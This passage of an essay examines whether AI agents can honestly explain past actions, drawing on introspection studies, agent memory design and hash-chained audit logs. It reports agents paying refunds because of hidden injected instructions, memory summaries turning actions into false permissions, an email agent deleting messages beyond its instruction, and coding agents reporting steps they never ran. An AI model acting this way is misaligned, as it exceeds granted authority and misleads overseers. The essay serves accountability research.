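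A more striking example comes from split-brain patients, whose surgeons had cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain to treat epilepsy. Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed a chicken's claw to the half of one patient's brain that controlled speech, and a snowy scene to the other half. With his left hand, he picked out a picture of a shovel, which went with the snow. When asked why, he said you need a shovel to clean out a chicken shed.

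Healthy people also defend choices they never made, an effect known as choice blindness. Petter Johansson and colleagues asked people to choose between photographs of faces, then secretly swapped the chosen picture for the other one. People noticed only 13 per cent of the swaps at the time, and many gave detailed reasons for preferring a face they had rejected. Wu found much the same with text. Fifty people chose the better of two AI responses and explained their choice over a series of trials, but on four trials each, the explanation page showed the response they had rejected. They caught 9 per cent of the swaps, and 39 of the 50 caught none. One participant chose a sensible explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the rejected response, which called Lucifer a planet, as specific and accurate.

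Some participants who did not notice the swap gave reasons that fitted their original choice instead of confabulating. People evidently keep some trace of why they chose, even when they overlook a swap.

### Telling a model that it chose something else

Wu ran a similar test on fifteen language models. Each model chose between two responses and justified its choice. The experimenter then calmly thanked it for preferring the other response. Nine models almost always objected, accepting the false statement in at most 1.5 per cent of trials. The other six accepted it in 4 to 33 per cent.

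The models had an advantage over the people, because their earlier answer was still in the context window. When Wu had them give only a choice at first, without justifying it, four of the fifteen became significantly easier to fool. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance of the false statements rose from 1.5 per cent to 51.7 per cent, even though it could still read its choice. Six models caught nearly all the false statements either way. For some models, then, an apparent memory of a preference depends heavily on how much they wrote about it.

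Pressure had a much larger effect than false information. When the experimenter described the choice correctly but pushed the model to reconsider, the typical model gave way about 91 per cent of the time. If the manager opens with "You approved this because the customer flattered you, didn't you?", she learns very little from the agent's agreement.

A record's label can also affect how strongly a model defends what is in it. In an experiment reported in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025), a model tended to stick to an earlier answer when the answer was presented as its own. The bias largely disappeared when researchers attributed the same answer to another model. The manager could check for this bias by giving the same log to two fresh sessions, labelled as the model's own in the first and as a colleague's in the second. If only the first session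 defends the refund, the label is probably the reason.

### When there was no earlier choice to report

Some explanations are wrong because the model has no earlier choice to remember. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) gave two open-weight models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, a list of ten options and told them to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". When later asked which option they had chosen, the models gave answers spread across all ten. They could not have been recalling a different secret choice from each run, because each model had the same text and weights in every run up to that point and was therefore in the same state.

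When the text did contain a secret choice, the models put about 99.9 per cent of their answer probability on that option. In another version, Shkolnikov let a model name an option at random and left the answer in the conversation. The model stuck to that option about 99 per cent of the time, and its explanations justified whichever one it had named. But when the text had given both a choice and a reason in advance, the model reported that reason. A model can therefore recover a reason from its context, but will readily supply one when the context contains none.

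Shkolnikov's work also raises the possibility that part of an act has no reason behind it. A model scores each possible next token, a word or fragment of a word, and software often picks at random among the high-scoring ones. In one test, the models answered factual questions about an equipment log. The software's settings left a false answer possible in 123 of 480 cases for Gemma and 31 of 480 for Qwen. In those cases, about one answer in five was false, sometimes even though the model had scored the true answer higher.

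Monday's agent might likewise have been more likely to refer the refund to a manager, but paid it by chance. An explanation that mentions only the broken goods would then leave out the most important cause. Repeated runs of the same case would show whether the agent nearly always pays or does so only occasionally.

### Planted words and stored intentions

The closest tests of whether a model knows what it meant to do use prefilling, in which someone other than the model writes the start of its reply. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) showed several of Anthropic's Claude models a sentence and asked for the first word that came to mind, but prefilled the reply with an unrelated word, such as "bread". When asked whether it had meant to say that word, the model usually said it was an accident.

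Lindsey then altered the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. Comparing the activations produced by "Tell me about bread" with those for other words gives a pattern that represents bread. Lindsey added this pattern to the activations for the original sentence, before the planted word. Across 50 pairs of sentences and words, Claude Opus 4.1 became much more likely to say it had intended the planted word. Adding the pattern for another word did not have this effect, and neither did adding the right pattern later, while the model was reading the question about its intention.

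So the model's verdict depended partly on its internal state before the word appeared, not just on whether the word looked odd in the text. That is better evidence than a fluent explanation. But the model also made up a reason why bread had come to mind, when the cause was Lindsey's intervention. It could be fairly sensitive to whether it had been about to say something and still make up the reason why.

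In another of Lindsey's tests, Opus 4.1 noticed and correctly named a planted concept about 20 per cent of the time. It gave no false alarms in 100 trials where no concept was planted. Lindsey calls the ability highly unreliable. The models tested are older than the best now in use, so these rates may not hold for current ones.

In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) looked for where a model stores such an intention. They used an open model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, and pairs of prompts, such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting" and a request to describe haggis. The model answered and then judged whether someone had prefilled the beginning of its answer. As a model reads, it stores intermediate results for each token and uses them to produce later tokens. G. and Lindsey replaced the stored results for the user's prompt with those from the paired prompt,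 without changing the visible text.

In one version, the model had freely chosen a food to write about. After the researchers swapped in the stored results from the haggis prompt, it wrongly reported that its answer had been prefilled. They could produce this mistake in all eight topics they tried. In the other version, they had prefilled an answer about haggis, and the model correctly reported this. Swapping in the haggis results then made the prefilled answer match the stored intention. Across five topics, this lowered the model's probability of reporting a prefill from between 0.56 and 0.99 to below 0.01 in four of them and 0.16 in the fifth.

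The swap worked even when the researchers made it after the answer was complete, just before the verdict. The model was therefore comparing its answer with something it had stored before it began to write. In the shop example, this suggests that an agent still in Monday's session has access to more than the words in its context window. But the prompts were very simple, and G. and Lindsey did not test agents, whose own text is mixed with tool results and documents. An intention to write about haggis is also much simpler than a decision to disregard a spending limit.

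Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, accept that Lindsey's models detected changes to their activations, but doubt that the models recognised these as changes to their own states. They gave four open-weight models prompts that pushed them towards a concept through text alone. The models often reported that someone had tampered with their activations, even after instructions on how to distinguish tampering from the effect of a prompt. The models may have noticed only that something was unusual. Singh and colleagues also re-examined experiments in which models predicted labels that researchers had derived from the models' own activations. Simple classifiers given only the input did as well, so the models could have succeeded without any knowledge of their own activations.

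*Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reaches a more favourable conclusion. It reports that frontier models have privileged access to their own policies, meaning their tendencies to respond in particular ways. This need not contradict the criticism from Singh and colleagues, who set a stricter standard by requiring a model to represent its own internal state as such. The manager only needs the agent's explanation to change when the cause of the decision changes. But Singh and colleagues' comparison with an outside reader still matters to her, because if any model given the same text could explain the refund equally well, questioning the agent that made it has no special value.

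### Why two findings on self-explanations seem to conflict

Doubts about models' explanations became prominent in 2023, when Miles Turpin and colleagues arranged example questions so that the correct answer was always option A. Models began to favour A, but their step-by-step explanations did not mention the pattern. Those models were much weaker than today's. Studies of newer models published in 2026 have produced mixed results.

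A negative result comes from *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (Szeider, 2026), which gave GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 the impossible task of submitting data to a system that rejected every attempt for a new reason. The models rated their own distress from 1 to 7 with each tool call. One tool was presented as clearing "processing strain" and restoring the system to baseline, but it had no effect on the task. After the models used it, their ratings fell by an average of 1.17 points, though none of the study's 200 runs succeeded. A tool with a neutral description produced smaller changes. The soothing description caused the drop even when the tool's response was neutral, and in two of the four models the drop persisted despite an explicit instruction to ignore such language.

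On the positive side, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether explanations help an observer predict what a model will do next. A model might judge whether a patient has heart disease and explain its answer. Other models then predicted its answer for a similar patient, first without the explanation and then with it. Mayne and colleagues measured the improvement as a share of the improvement that was possible:

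gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If an explanation raises the accuracy of predictions from 80 to 84 per cent, for example, it has closed a fifth of the gap to perfect prediction. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, explanations closed between 11 and 37 per cent of this gap. A model's own explanations helped more than those written by other models that had given the same answer, including stronger ones. This suggests that a model's own explanations contained some knowledge the other models lacked.

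However, between 5 and 15 per cent of explanations led every predictor to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue straight into four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it made the car swerve into the men.

Part of the conflict arises because the studies measured different things. Szeider asked models to rate an inner state, while Mayne and colleagues asked them for the reasons behind a decision. Szeider's test also assumes that a rating should stay the same if the task does. But as Szeider acknowledges, the soothing words may have changed something inside the model, in which case the lower rating was accurate. The studies also set different standards. Ratings fail Szeider's test if a single irrelevant influence changes them, whereas explanations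 can pass Mayne and colleagues' test if they are useful on average, even if many are wrong.

Both results could therefore be true of the refund agent. Its explanations might help the manager predict which refunds it will approve next month, but still change with the wording of its instructions or mislead her about this refund. The second of the four tests is whether the agent acted on the reasons it gave, and for that test the individual case matters more than the average.

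Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) add in *From Plausible to Actionable* that many existing tests of explanations are unsuited to language models. Researchers often delete the words that an explanation cites and see whether the decision changes. But a model's output can also change from run to run or after a small change in punctuation, and asking for an explanation may itself change the decision. Researchers testing the refund agent would therefore need to rerun it many times, and should ask for an explanation only after the payment.

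### Signs of an accurate report inside the model

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, looked for a way to recognise accurate self-reports without relying on their content. They trained a model to choose on behalf of invented characters, such as Gregor Samsa, who was buying a washing machine and gave a weight to each feature, including noise and price. The researchers set these weights at random and never told the model what they were. The model learned only from examples of choices, then had to state the weights in a separate session.

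The model learned to choose well long before it could describe how it chose. Early in training, its choices correlated at 0.82 with the intended preferences, but the weights it reported correlated at only about 0.25 with the weights its choices implied. Later, these correlations rose to 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained it to report anything. An agent that handles refunds competently may therefore be unable to describe its own criteria, and only a test would reveal this.

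Atkinson and colleagues then made 32 matched pairs of models. Both models in each pair chose well, but only one reported accurately. The researchers measured which parts of each model's added training mattered for choosing and which mattered for reporting. On a scale where 1 means identical, the average similarity between the two sets of parts was 0.34 in the accurate reporters and 0.08 in the inaccurate ones. The accurate reporters seemed to use some of the same parts for both tasks.

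The method is promising because it tests for a causal link between a decision and the report of it. But it requires access to the model's weights, which a shop renting a model from a provider doesn't have, and it has worked only on simple preferences that the researchers had trained into the model. Those preferences are also lasting tendencies. A fresh session on Friday could perhaps report how the model generally weighs complaints against limits without any record of Monday, but it could not identify from its weights which consideration decided a particular refund.

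### Replaying the session or summarising it

A model computes its internal state from its weights and the text so far, which suggests that the form of the record matters a great deal. In verbatim replay, the operator saves Monday's complete text and feeds it back into the same weights. The model should then recompute much of the state from which it approved the refund. Friday's question comes at the end, and later text does not change the results already stored for earlier text, so the model can use those results much as it could have on Monday.

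Engineers already rely on this property to check whether companies that host models are running the right ones. In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) fed a model's prompt and output into a trusted copy and compared each token with the one the copy would have produced. More than 98 per cent matched when both used the same random seed, a number that fixes the software's random draws. The match is not exact because computers round numbers, and the order of the calculations affects the rounding. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which 1,000 runs of one model on the same input, with no random draws, gave 80 different outputs.

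An exact replay would need more than the text. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) lists the model version, the exact bytes of the prompt, the software and hardware, the other requests processed at the same time, and the random state, and warns that even these do not guarantee an identical result. The manager probably doesn't need that precision, since small rounding differences should rarely change what a decision was based on. But she does need the whole text, including the instructions, the tool descriptions, the customer's message and everything the model wrote. The action log leaves out most of this text, so loading it into Friday's session is not a verbatim replay.

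| What Friday's session receives | What the model can recompute | What its explanation can draw on |
|---|---|---|
| Full text, same weights | Much of the state behind the payment | That state, the text and its general tendencies |
| Full text, different model | That model's own response to the text | Inference from the text |
| Summary, same weights | The state that the summary produces | Inference from the summary and its general tendencies |
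| Action log, same weights | The state that the log produces | Inference from the outward steps and its general tendencies |

All this is an inference from how models compute, and nobody in the studies above tested it on an agent's decision. Replay would make the earlier state available, but the model might not use it. Lindsey's models had their earlier activations available and still invented reasons for saying "bread". Replay also can't show that the text is genuine. As Karvonen and colleagues point out, a model will compute internal states for any text, including text it never wrote. If someone forged Monday's transcript, replaying it on Friday would give the agent internal states that match the forgery.

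### An experiment to test the difference

A test needs some way of knowing the real reason without asking the agent. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes a suitable method, using the example of a support agent that pays a refund because a customer's message contains a hidden instruction to do so. Shah's software returns to each step of the run, lets the agent decide again many times, and counts how often the bad outcome recurs. The agent became committed at the last step where deciding again still clearly changes how often it recurs. This step often comes before the payment, which may only carry out an earlier decision. In simulated cases with a known cause, the method found the right step. By contrast, Shah reports that models asked to identify the faulty step from a transcript have been only about 14 per cent accurate on a standard test.

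Researchers could combine this with the prefill experiments as follows.

1. Run an agent built on an open-weight model on several hundred refund requests with simulated payments. Some messages mention broken goods, some falsely claim a manager's approval, and some do both. Save the complete text.
2. For each refund over the limit, remove one claim at a time and rerun the decision many times. If payments become rare only without the claim of approval, that claim was the main cause.
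3. Ask why the agent paid, using the same neutral words, in the original session and in each of the four situations in the table.
4. Compare each explanation with the cause found in step 2.

If replaying a session verbatim restores an agent's access to its reasons for acting, a model with the same weights should explain the actions about as accurately from the full text as it did in the original session. Its explanations should also be more accurate than those it gives from a summary, or those a different but equally capable model gives from the same full text. If the other model does just as well, the agent's account shows only that it can interpret the text well.

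Even if the same weights showed a clear advantage, the model might be guessing well from its general tendencies. The researchers could resolve this with the swap that G. and Lindsey used. They would take two messages of equal length, one that led to payment because of the damage and one that led to payment because of the supposed approval, and exchange the stored results while leaving the visible text unchanged. If the explanation changed to match the swapped results, the model would be drawing on its recomputed state. If the explanation still followed the text, replay would have given the manager a more complete record but not a more reliable account from the model of why it acted.

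### Whether saved reasoning supplies the missing reasons

Many models write out their reasoning before they act. If the harness saves this reasoning trace, the manager has a much better record than the line in the agent's notes. The model wrote the trace before making the payment, so the trace could not have been an excuse made up afterward. The trace was also part of the model's input as it continued, so it may have helped cause the payment. It might distinguish the two possible Mondays that look the same in the action log. A trace that includes "a manager has already approved this, so the limit does not apply" suggests that the false claim of approval led to the payment, whereas one that mentions only the damage suggests that the complaint did.

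But a trace is still text that the model produced, and it may leave out what mattered. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, compared step-by-step reasoning with explanations that models gave after answering. Both helped other models and people predict the answers to related questions, but the reasoning had no clear advantage. With a weaker model as the judge, accuracy rose by an average of 30.2 percentage points with the reasoning and 31.5 with the later explanations. With a stronger judge, the gains were 14.9 and 15.6 points. The models they studied, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3, wrote out their steps because they were prompted to, so the result may not carry over to newer models trained to reason at length. Mayne and colleagues did include recent models, though, and found that reasoning traces, like explanations written for users, were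 helpful on average but imperfect.

A trace can even describe the situation correctly without giving the reason the agent acted. In *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, Chacón Sartori (2026) had models tune software and explain their changes. In one task, the models often made changes that worked despite misidentifying the cause. In another, they often diagnosed the problem correctly but failed to fix it. Chacón Sartori concludes that a good explanation also needs what philosophers call a basing relation, meaning that the agent acts on the reason it gives. The manager's trace might correctly state that the goods were broken and the customer was loyal, even if the payment depended on neither fact.

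She can check this by editing the trace and rerunning the decision from that point. If the agent stops paying once she deletes the sentence about a manager's approval, that sentence probably mattered. If it pays just as often, the sentence was unnecessary. The claim in the customer's message may have had the same effect directly, though, so she should also try removing it there. Like verbatim replay, this test requires the full text and the original model. If the provider returns only a summary of the trace, or has retired the model, she can still read the stated reasons but can't test them.

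## Who writes and edits an agent's memory

The notes that the shop's agent reads on Friday may differ from the notes it wrote on Monday. Other people and programs can add to an agent's memory, shorten it, correct it or delete parts, and the text often shows no trace of the change. The manager can't judge how reliable the line about broken goods is until she knows who wrote it and who could have changed it since.

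### How entries get into a memory, and out of it

On Anthropic's service for hosted agents, an agent's memory files can be edited by the agent, the operator, and any other agents that share them. Anthropic's *Using agent memory* explains that the operator can fill the store before the agent first runs, correct a file later, or make the store read-only. Anthropic warns that outsiders can also influence memory indirectly, because untrusted text, such as a customer's message, may lead an agent to save harmful content that later sessions treat as trusted.

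In other systems, software writes the memory in the background. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* distinguishes saved memories, which are separate items kept by the user or ChatGPT, from a broader summary that the system continually updates. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* explains that a process called "dreaming" selects useful information from past chats. ChatGPT's factual recall score rose from 67.9 per cent in 2025 to 82.8 per cent in 2026, but the newer system still misses some of what users told it.

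Users can correct or delete much of what ChatGPT remembers, but deleting a chat may leave behind a saved memory that came from it, and choosing "Don't mention this again" does not delete the source. OpenAI may also keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days. The summary shown to users can omit details that ChatGPT still uses.

In *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025) studied 22 agentic systems and proposed that regulators require memory that users can easily inspect and edit. They point out that a memory may contain wrong guesses about a person, who should be able to correct them. This makes sense for a user's preferences, but a customer who could edit a shop agent's notes could also change the record of his complaint about broken goods in his own favor. The shop could avoid this by letting him attach a correction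 without replacing the original entry.

### Whose account the software keeps

The question of whose account survives is clearest in AI companions, which people use as friends or partners. In *A Life of Its Own*, Feng, Xiao and Shen (2026) examined the code and prompts of twelve open-source companion and assistant projects, and interviewed ten women who had built or modified their own companions. Companions and assistants use much the same memory software but often store different things. GAIA, an assistant, accepts the user's statements as evidence about the user and excludes the assistant's claims. Miru, a companion, also stores the model's impressions of the user, which the user has never confirmed. Users can't tell from a familiar-sounding reply whether it came from their own statements or the model's impressions.

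Some companions also keep a history of themselves. One called pulse runs on a timer that starts the model even when the user sends nothing, and offers it activities, including rest. If the model chooses rest, the software saves a short note about it and includes the note in later runs, so the companion can tell its user about a quiet afternoon. Another project, dylan-heartbeat, writes diary entries about the times it decided not to send a message, but Feng and colleagues found no code that returns those entries to the model. The diary can't work as the companion's memory the way Otto's notebook works as his, because the companion never reads it.

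The software also prompts pulse's model to revise any record about itself, the user or their relationship that has stayed unchanged for 30 days. This may suit a companion that is meant to grow, but it would be a bad rule for the refund notes, because the manager most needs the original wording when a dispute is old. Ombre Brain, a memory component, uses a scoring formula to decide which entries stay readily available. It moves entries to an archive unless they are important, emotionally intense or often recalled.

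Several of the women chose not to look at everything their companions wrote. One rarely interfered with her companion's diaries, but asked for a deletion when the companion revealed her occupation in a forum post. Feng and colleagues propose a principle of "protective visibility". Users need not read what an agent writes about itself, but they should be able to inspect and correct records about themselves and actions that affect outsiders. The refund affects an outsider, so even a manager who wanted to respect the agent's privacy would have good reason to read its notes about the refund. The researchers read the code without running it, so the study shows how developers set up these systems but not how the systems behave in use.

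### Author and custodian

For answerability, the most important facts about a record are who wrote it and who can later change or delete it. The party that can change or delete it is the record's custodian.

| | The agent can change it | Only the operator can change it |
|---|---|---|
| **The agent wrote it** | Working notes: most like the agent's own memory, but weak evidence, because the agent could have shaped them | Saved versions of those notes: good evidence of what the agent wrote, but not that it was true |
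| **Someone else wrote it** | A summary or log in a folder that the agent can edit: not the agent's own account, and not safe from its changes | The action log: the best evidence against the agent, but the least its own, and the operator could have shaped it |

An agent can shape its notes without being dishonest. In Monday's session, the agent chose what to write down, and leaving out the $500 limit made the refund look more reasonable than it was. The action log avoids this problem, but the agent had no part in writing it and, in an audit-log set-up, never reads it.

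The shop can also have an interest in what the log contains. If its insurer claimed that nobody told the agent about the limit, the shop, which keeps the log, would want it to show that the agent opened the policy file on Monday. A record can therefore be strong evidence against the agent but weak evidence for the company that keeps it. The agent is at most a joint custodian of its own notes, since on Anthropic's service the operator can edit any memory file.

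A reasonable compromise is to save versions of the agent's own notes in a log it can't alter, such as Anthropic's change log. If the agent wrote "the customer says the goods arrived broken" in Monday's session and shortened this to "the goods arrived broken" in Wednesday's, the manager can compare the two and see that the claim became more certain without anyone checking it.

### How ordinary summaries corrupt a memory

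Changes like that one are common, and they can turn an agent's record of what it did into a record of what it was allowed to do. Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol (2026), in *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering*, tested this with pairs of models. One model, the writer, condensed an organisation's messages into a memory. Another, the executor, received only that memory and decided whether to carry out a request. A hidden ledger recorded what the organisation had actually permitted. In one case, an approver let a buyer spend up to $6,000 with a caterer on lunches and coffee, and later narrowed this to lunches. An accounting record then listed the caterer under lunches and reception refreshments. The writer added refreshments to the stored permission, and the executor ordered $6,000 of refreshments.

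In a further experiment, the researchers added a line to the history after each request, stating what the executor had decided, and the writer updated the memory from it. Over three rounds, the seven writer models created 171 permission records that cited only these lines. In a control with equally frequent updates but no information in the added lines, they created 4. Nearly all of the failures traced to the agent's own lines came from mistaking an order, a refusal or a referral to someone else for permission.

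In the shop, the log might record on Monday that the agent paid $4,800 for damaged goods. By Wednesday, an automatic summary could have turned this entry into a rule that the agent may pay up to $4,800 for damaged goods. On Friday the agent would cite the rule as its excuse, although the rule came from its own breach of the limit. The explanation would fail the test of an accurate record even though nobody had lied or tampered with anything.

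These false permissions had a fairly small effect on conduct. After three rounds, the rate of unauthorised actions was 2.7 percentage points higher than in the control. Executors also carried out legitimate requests at a rate 14.3 points lower, partly, it seems, because genuine permissions had disappeared from memory. Telling the writers to record only what an authorised approver had granted cut the false permissions by 91 per cent but did not restore the rate of legitimate actions.

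Cerruti and colleagues also show that the fault lies in the memory rather than the executor. When a memory contained a false permission, executors acted on it in 99.0 per cent of trials. When the researchers corrected the memory and repeated the same requests, only 1 of 390 went through. Rebuilding the memory from the full history after every three blocks of messages reduced unauthorised actions from an average of 27.7 per cent to 4.3 per cent, which is a good reason to keep the original messages after summarising them. The opposite error, losing a restriction, has already caused harm outside the laboratory. In February 2026, an email agent lost its owner's instruction to confirm before acting when software condensed its context, and it deleted more than two hundred messages that the owner had only asked it to review.

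A summary can also preserve a claim and drop its source. Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, gave models pairs of histories that contained the same claim, for example that the user lives in Seattle. In one history the claim came from the user, and in the other it came from a source with no authority to settle the matter. Of 49 combinations of model and summarising method, 48 at least sometimes stored the unauthorised claim as if it were authoritative. The remaining combination avoided the error only because it stored none of the unauthorised claims. On average, the error occurred in only 17.8 per cent of cases, and in most of the others the claim never entered the memory.

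When the system predicted and saved a label for each memory, stating whether the memory's source could authorise an action, unauthorised actions fell from 16.9 per cent to zero and success on legitimate tasks hardly changed. However, Zhan and colleagues had chosen the acting model partly because it followed such labels well.

A simpler label worked less well in *Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026). Kwon gave five models a false statement that an employee called Alice had administrator access, varying only the wording. The models granted her requests just as often when the statement was a bare assertion as when it falsely cited an official record. They granted far fewer requests or none when it included "probably" or "rumor has it", but most still treated "reportedly" as a plain assertion. Two commercial memory products turned tentative remarks about Alice into flat statements every time,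 and adding the tag "unverified" afterwards only partly reversed the effect.

A second source worked better. When three of the models could also consult a reliable staff directory, none made a wrong grant. This is another reason for the manager to save customers' messages and any photographs of the goods. Kwon also recommends keeping the tentative wording in the first place, which is easy and would have preserved "the customer says".

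Even a fully accurate memory can mislead an agent. In *Beyond the Shadows of Plato's Cave*, Tran, Huang and colleagues (2026) use "false memory" to mean experience that an agent wrongly applies to a new situation, as when a self-driving system that learned in the United States has to drive in Britain. To detect such cases, they kept the agent's memories fixed, changed the situation in the question, and measured how the model's internal state shifted before it answered. The measure ranked a false case above a sound one between 76.2 and 96.7 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50, and it detected cases that the answers alone did not reveal. If the shop's agent had handled fifty honest claims about damage, it might have trusted the fifty-first too readily. Every entry in its memory would be true, so a check for tampering would find nothing wrong.

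### A forged page and a missing one

If so many parties can change an agent's memory, we need a way to tell which entries belong to the agent's own history and which are merely stored in its files. Possible criteria are who wrote the entry, whether the agent endorsed it in the past, what caused it, and whether the agent can contest it. Two cases help to test these criteria. In the first, Otto's nephew imitates Otto's handwriting and writes "Lent Peter $4,800 because his roof fell in" on a page he adds to the notebook. There was no loan, but Otto reads the page and believes it. In the second, the shop deletes the agent's notes about Monday's refund because they are embarrassing.

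An authorship test excludes the forged page because Otto didn't write it. It would also exclude a true page that his daughter wrote at his dictation, and the agent's entire action log, which the agent didn't write. The test gives no grounds for objecting to the deletion, because the agent wrote every note that remains.

One of the conditions for counting Otto's notebook as his memory is that he endorsed its contents in the past. This condition handles the dictated page better, since Otto could have read and approved it at the time, and it also excludes the forged page. But Otto can't apply the test himself, because the forged page looks like something he once endorsed. The test also doesn't clearly count against the deletion, because the agent accepted its notes one at a time and nobody ever asked it to endorse the collection as complete.

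Testing entries by their causal origin gives better results in both cases. On this view, an entry belongs to Otto's history only if it comes, by a reliable route, from something he did. The forged page would fail even if his nephew had guessed correctly and Otto had lent Peter the money. The action log passes although the agent didn't write it. Deleting the notes removes evidence of the history but doesn't change it, which agrees with Butler's remark that forgetting an action makes no difference to what happened. An entry's origin settles which act the entry is about, but not whether Friday's session is the agent that acted on Monday.

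The power to contest an entry affects whether others may fairly hold someone to the record. It can't be what makes a history his, because a defendant can dispute a police file that never becomes part of his memory. Otto can't dispute the forged page from the notebook alone, but he could with a bank statement that shows no payment to Peter. The shop's agent likewise needs access to something besides its notes. Deletion is harder to contest, because nobody can object to the loss of an entry without some sign that it existed.

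Deleting an entry may also leave its effects in place. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which agents derived new skills from earlier ones, some of them harmful. Removing the harmful originals recovered little of the lost performance, while removing everything derived from them recovered more. Similarly, the shop's agent could keep following a lesson from Monday's refund after the shop had deleted the notes explaining where the lesson came from.

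Lin and colleagues propose five requirements for governing memory:

- control over who may write to it
- visible provenance
- limits on who can retrieve what
- the ability to restore an earlier state
- proof that deleted material is gone

The last two can conflict, because a memory store that can restore a deleted episode has not really erased it. A shop, for example, might have to erase a customer's address while keeping proof that a refund took place.

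### Provenance and a chain of three entries

Readers can't tell from an entry's text what caused it, so a system has to save its provenance separately. In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ask how the system produced these provenance records and what protects them from modification. A source that the harness recorded automatically deserves more trust than one the model named afterwards. Their survey of 71 works found little reporting of records that would reveal tampering. Wang and colleagues also distinguish influence from support, since a false memory can cause an action without justifying it. If metadata shows that the agent opened a note before it paid, the manager can conclude that the note may have affected the payment, but not that it was a good reason to pay.

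The usual way to reveal tampering relies on a hash, a number that a program calculates from a text and that changes if the text does. Anthropic's memory system provides a hash of each file's contents, which lets software confirm that nobody has altered the file since it last read it. A hash-chained log goes further by calculating each entry's hash from that entry and the hash before it:

hₙ = H(eₙ, hₙ₋₁)

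Here eₙ is the nth entry, hₙ is its hash, and H is the hash function. A toy function makes the effect easy to check by hand. It starts from zero and, for each refund, multiplies the previous hash by 31, adds the amount in dollars, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 997. Suppose the agent made three refunds on Monday.

| Entry | Amount | Hash in the original log | Hash if someone changes entry 2 to $480 | Hash if someone deletes entry 2 |
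|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $120 | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| 2 | $4,800 | 544 | 212 | – |
| 3 | $60 | 972 | 650 | 789 |

If the shop gives its insurer the final hash, 972, on Monday evening, the insurer can later ask for the log and repeat the calculation. Either change to the second entry produces a different final hash. The insurer doesn't need to see the entries on Monday, so the shop can keep its customers' details private until a dispute arises.

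The toy function is easy to cheat, because raising the second refund by $997, to $5,797, leaves every hash the same. Real logs use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody has published a practical way to find two texts with the same hash.

Even a sound hash function protects the log only if someone outside the shop holds a hash. A shop that keeps the only copy can change the second entry, recalculate the hashes from there on and present a consistent chain. Storing the history with another company helps, although the shop may still have some control over it. On Anthropic's service, operators can redact old versions, and Anthropic's *Memory Versions* describes a field that identifies who performed an operation. According to i-SCOOP, versions remain after the memory itself is deleted, but Anthropic keeps them for only 30 days, except for recent versions, which it keeps longer. An auditor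 who arrives three months after the shop deleted its agent's notes may find little left to compare.

A shop that has to erase personal details can build its chain from a separate hash of each entry's text, then delete the text and keep the hash. The auditor can still confirm that an entry existed and that its text is missing, so she can at least ask about it.

A hash chain can't show that an entry was true when the harness or the agent wrote it. If Monday's session recorded a customer's lie about broken goods, the chain preserves the lie exactly. If the log leaves out the customer's message, its hashes will be the same whether the agent paid because of the damage or because of a false claim of approval. The chain can't reveal an event that nobody logged. It also can't identify who wrote an entry unless the entry carries a digital signature, and a signature proves only that someone had the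 right key. Even an intact text may not determine the state a model was in when it acted. Lin and colleagues cite experiments in which a model that reused stored internal results sometimes decided differently from one that recomputed them from the same visible text.

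## What agents report compared with what their logs show

The agent may describe Monday's log wrongly even if nobody has altered it. The best evidence on how often this happens comes from software development, because coding agents are widespread and some developers publish complete records of their sessions. When a coding agent finishes a task, it writes a report of what it did, which researchers can compare with the harness's action log.

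### How much of the work a report covers

In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) analysed 5,851 sessions from SWE-chat, a public collection of coding sessions that developers agreed to share. Software split the agent's final report from each session into separate claims and matched them to the 355,942 tool calls in the logs. On average, a report mentioned 9.4 per cent of the session's actions. A model that used only the report to estimate how many actions of each type the agent had taken scored 0.20, where 1 is perfect.

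These figures make the reports look less complete than they are, because the method matched each claim to at most one action. If an agent truthfully reported "I updated the twelve test files", it would get credit for one edit. The typical session had 59 actions and a report with four claims, so the report could cover at most 7 per cent of the actions. A good report also wouldn't list every file the agent opened. Reports left out only about 1.6 percentage points more of the log in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code than in other sessions, so a short report is not a warning sign.

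Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tested whether reports drift towards what the agent had planned to do. They sorted planned steps, logged actions and reported claims into six types, such as reading, writing and running commands, and calculated:

repair = C(R, P) − C(R, L)

C(R, P) is the share of the report's steps that appear in the same order in the plan, and C(R, L) is the share that appear in the same order in the log. Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests. It reads and edits the file but never runs the tests, then reports that it edited the file and ran the tests. Both reported steps are in the plan but only one is in the log, so C(R, P) − C(R, L) = 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. A positive difference means the report matches the plan more closely than it matches the log.

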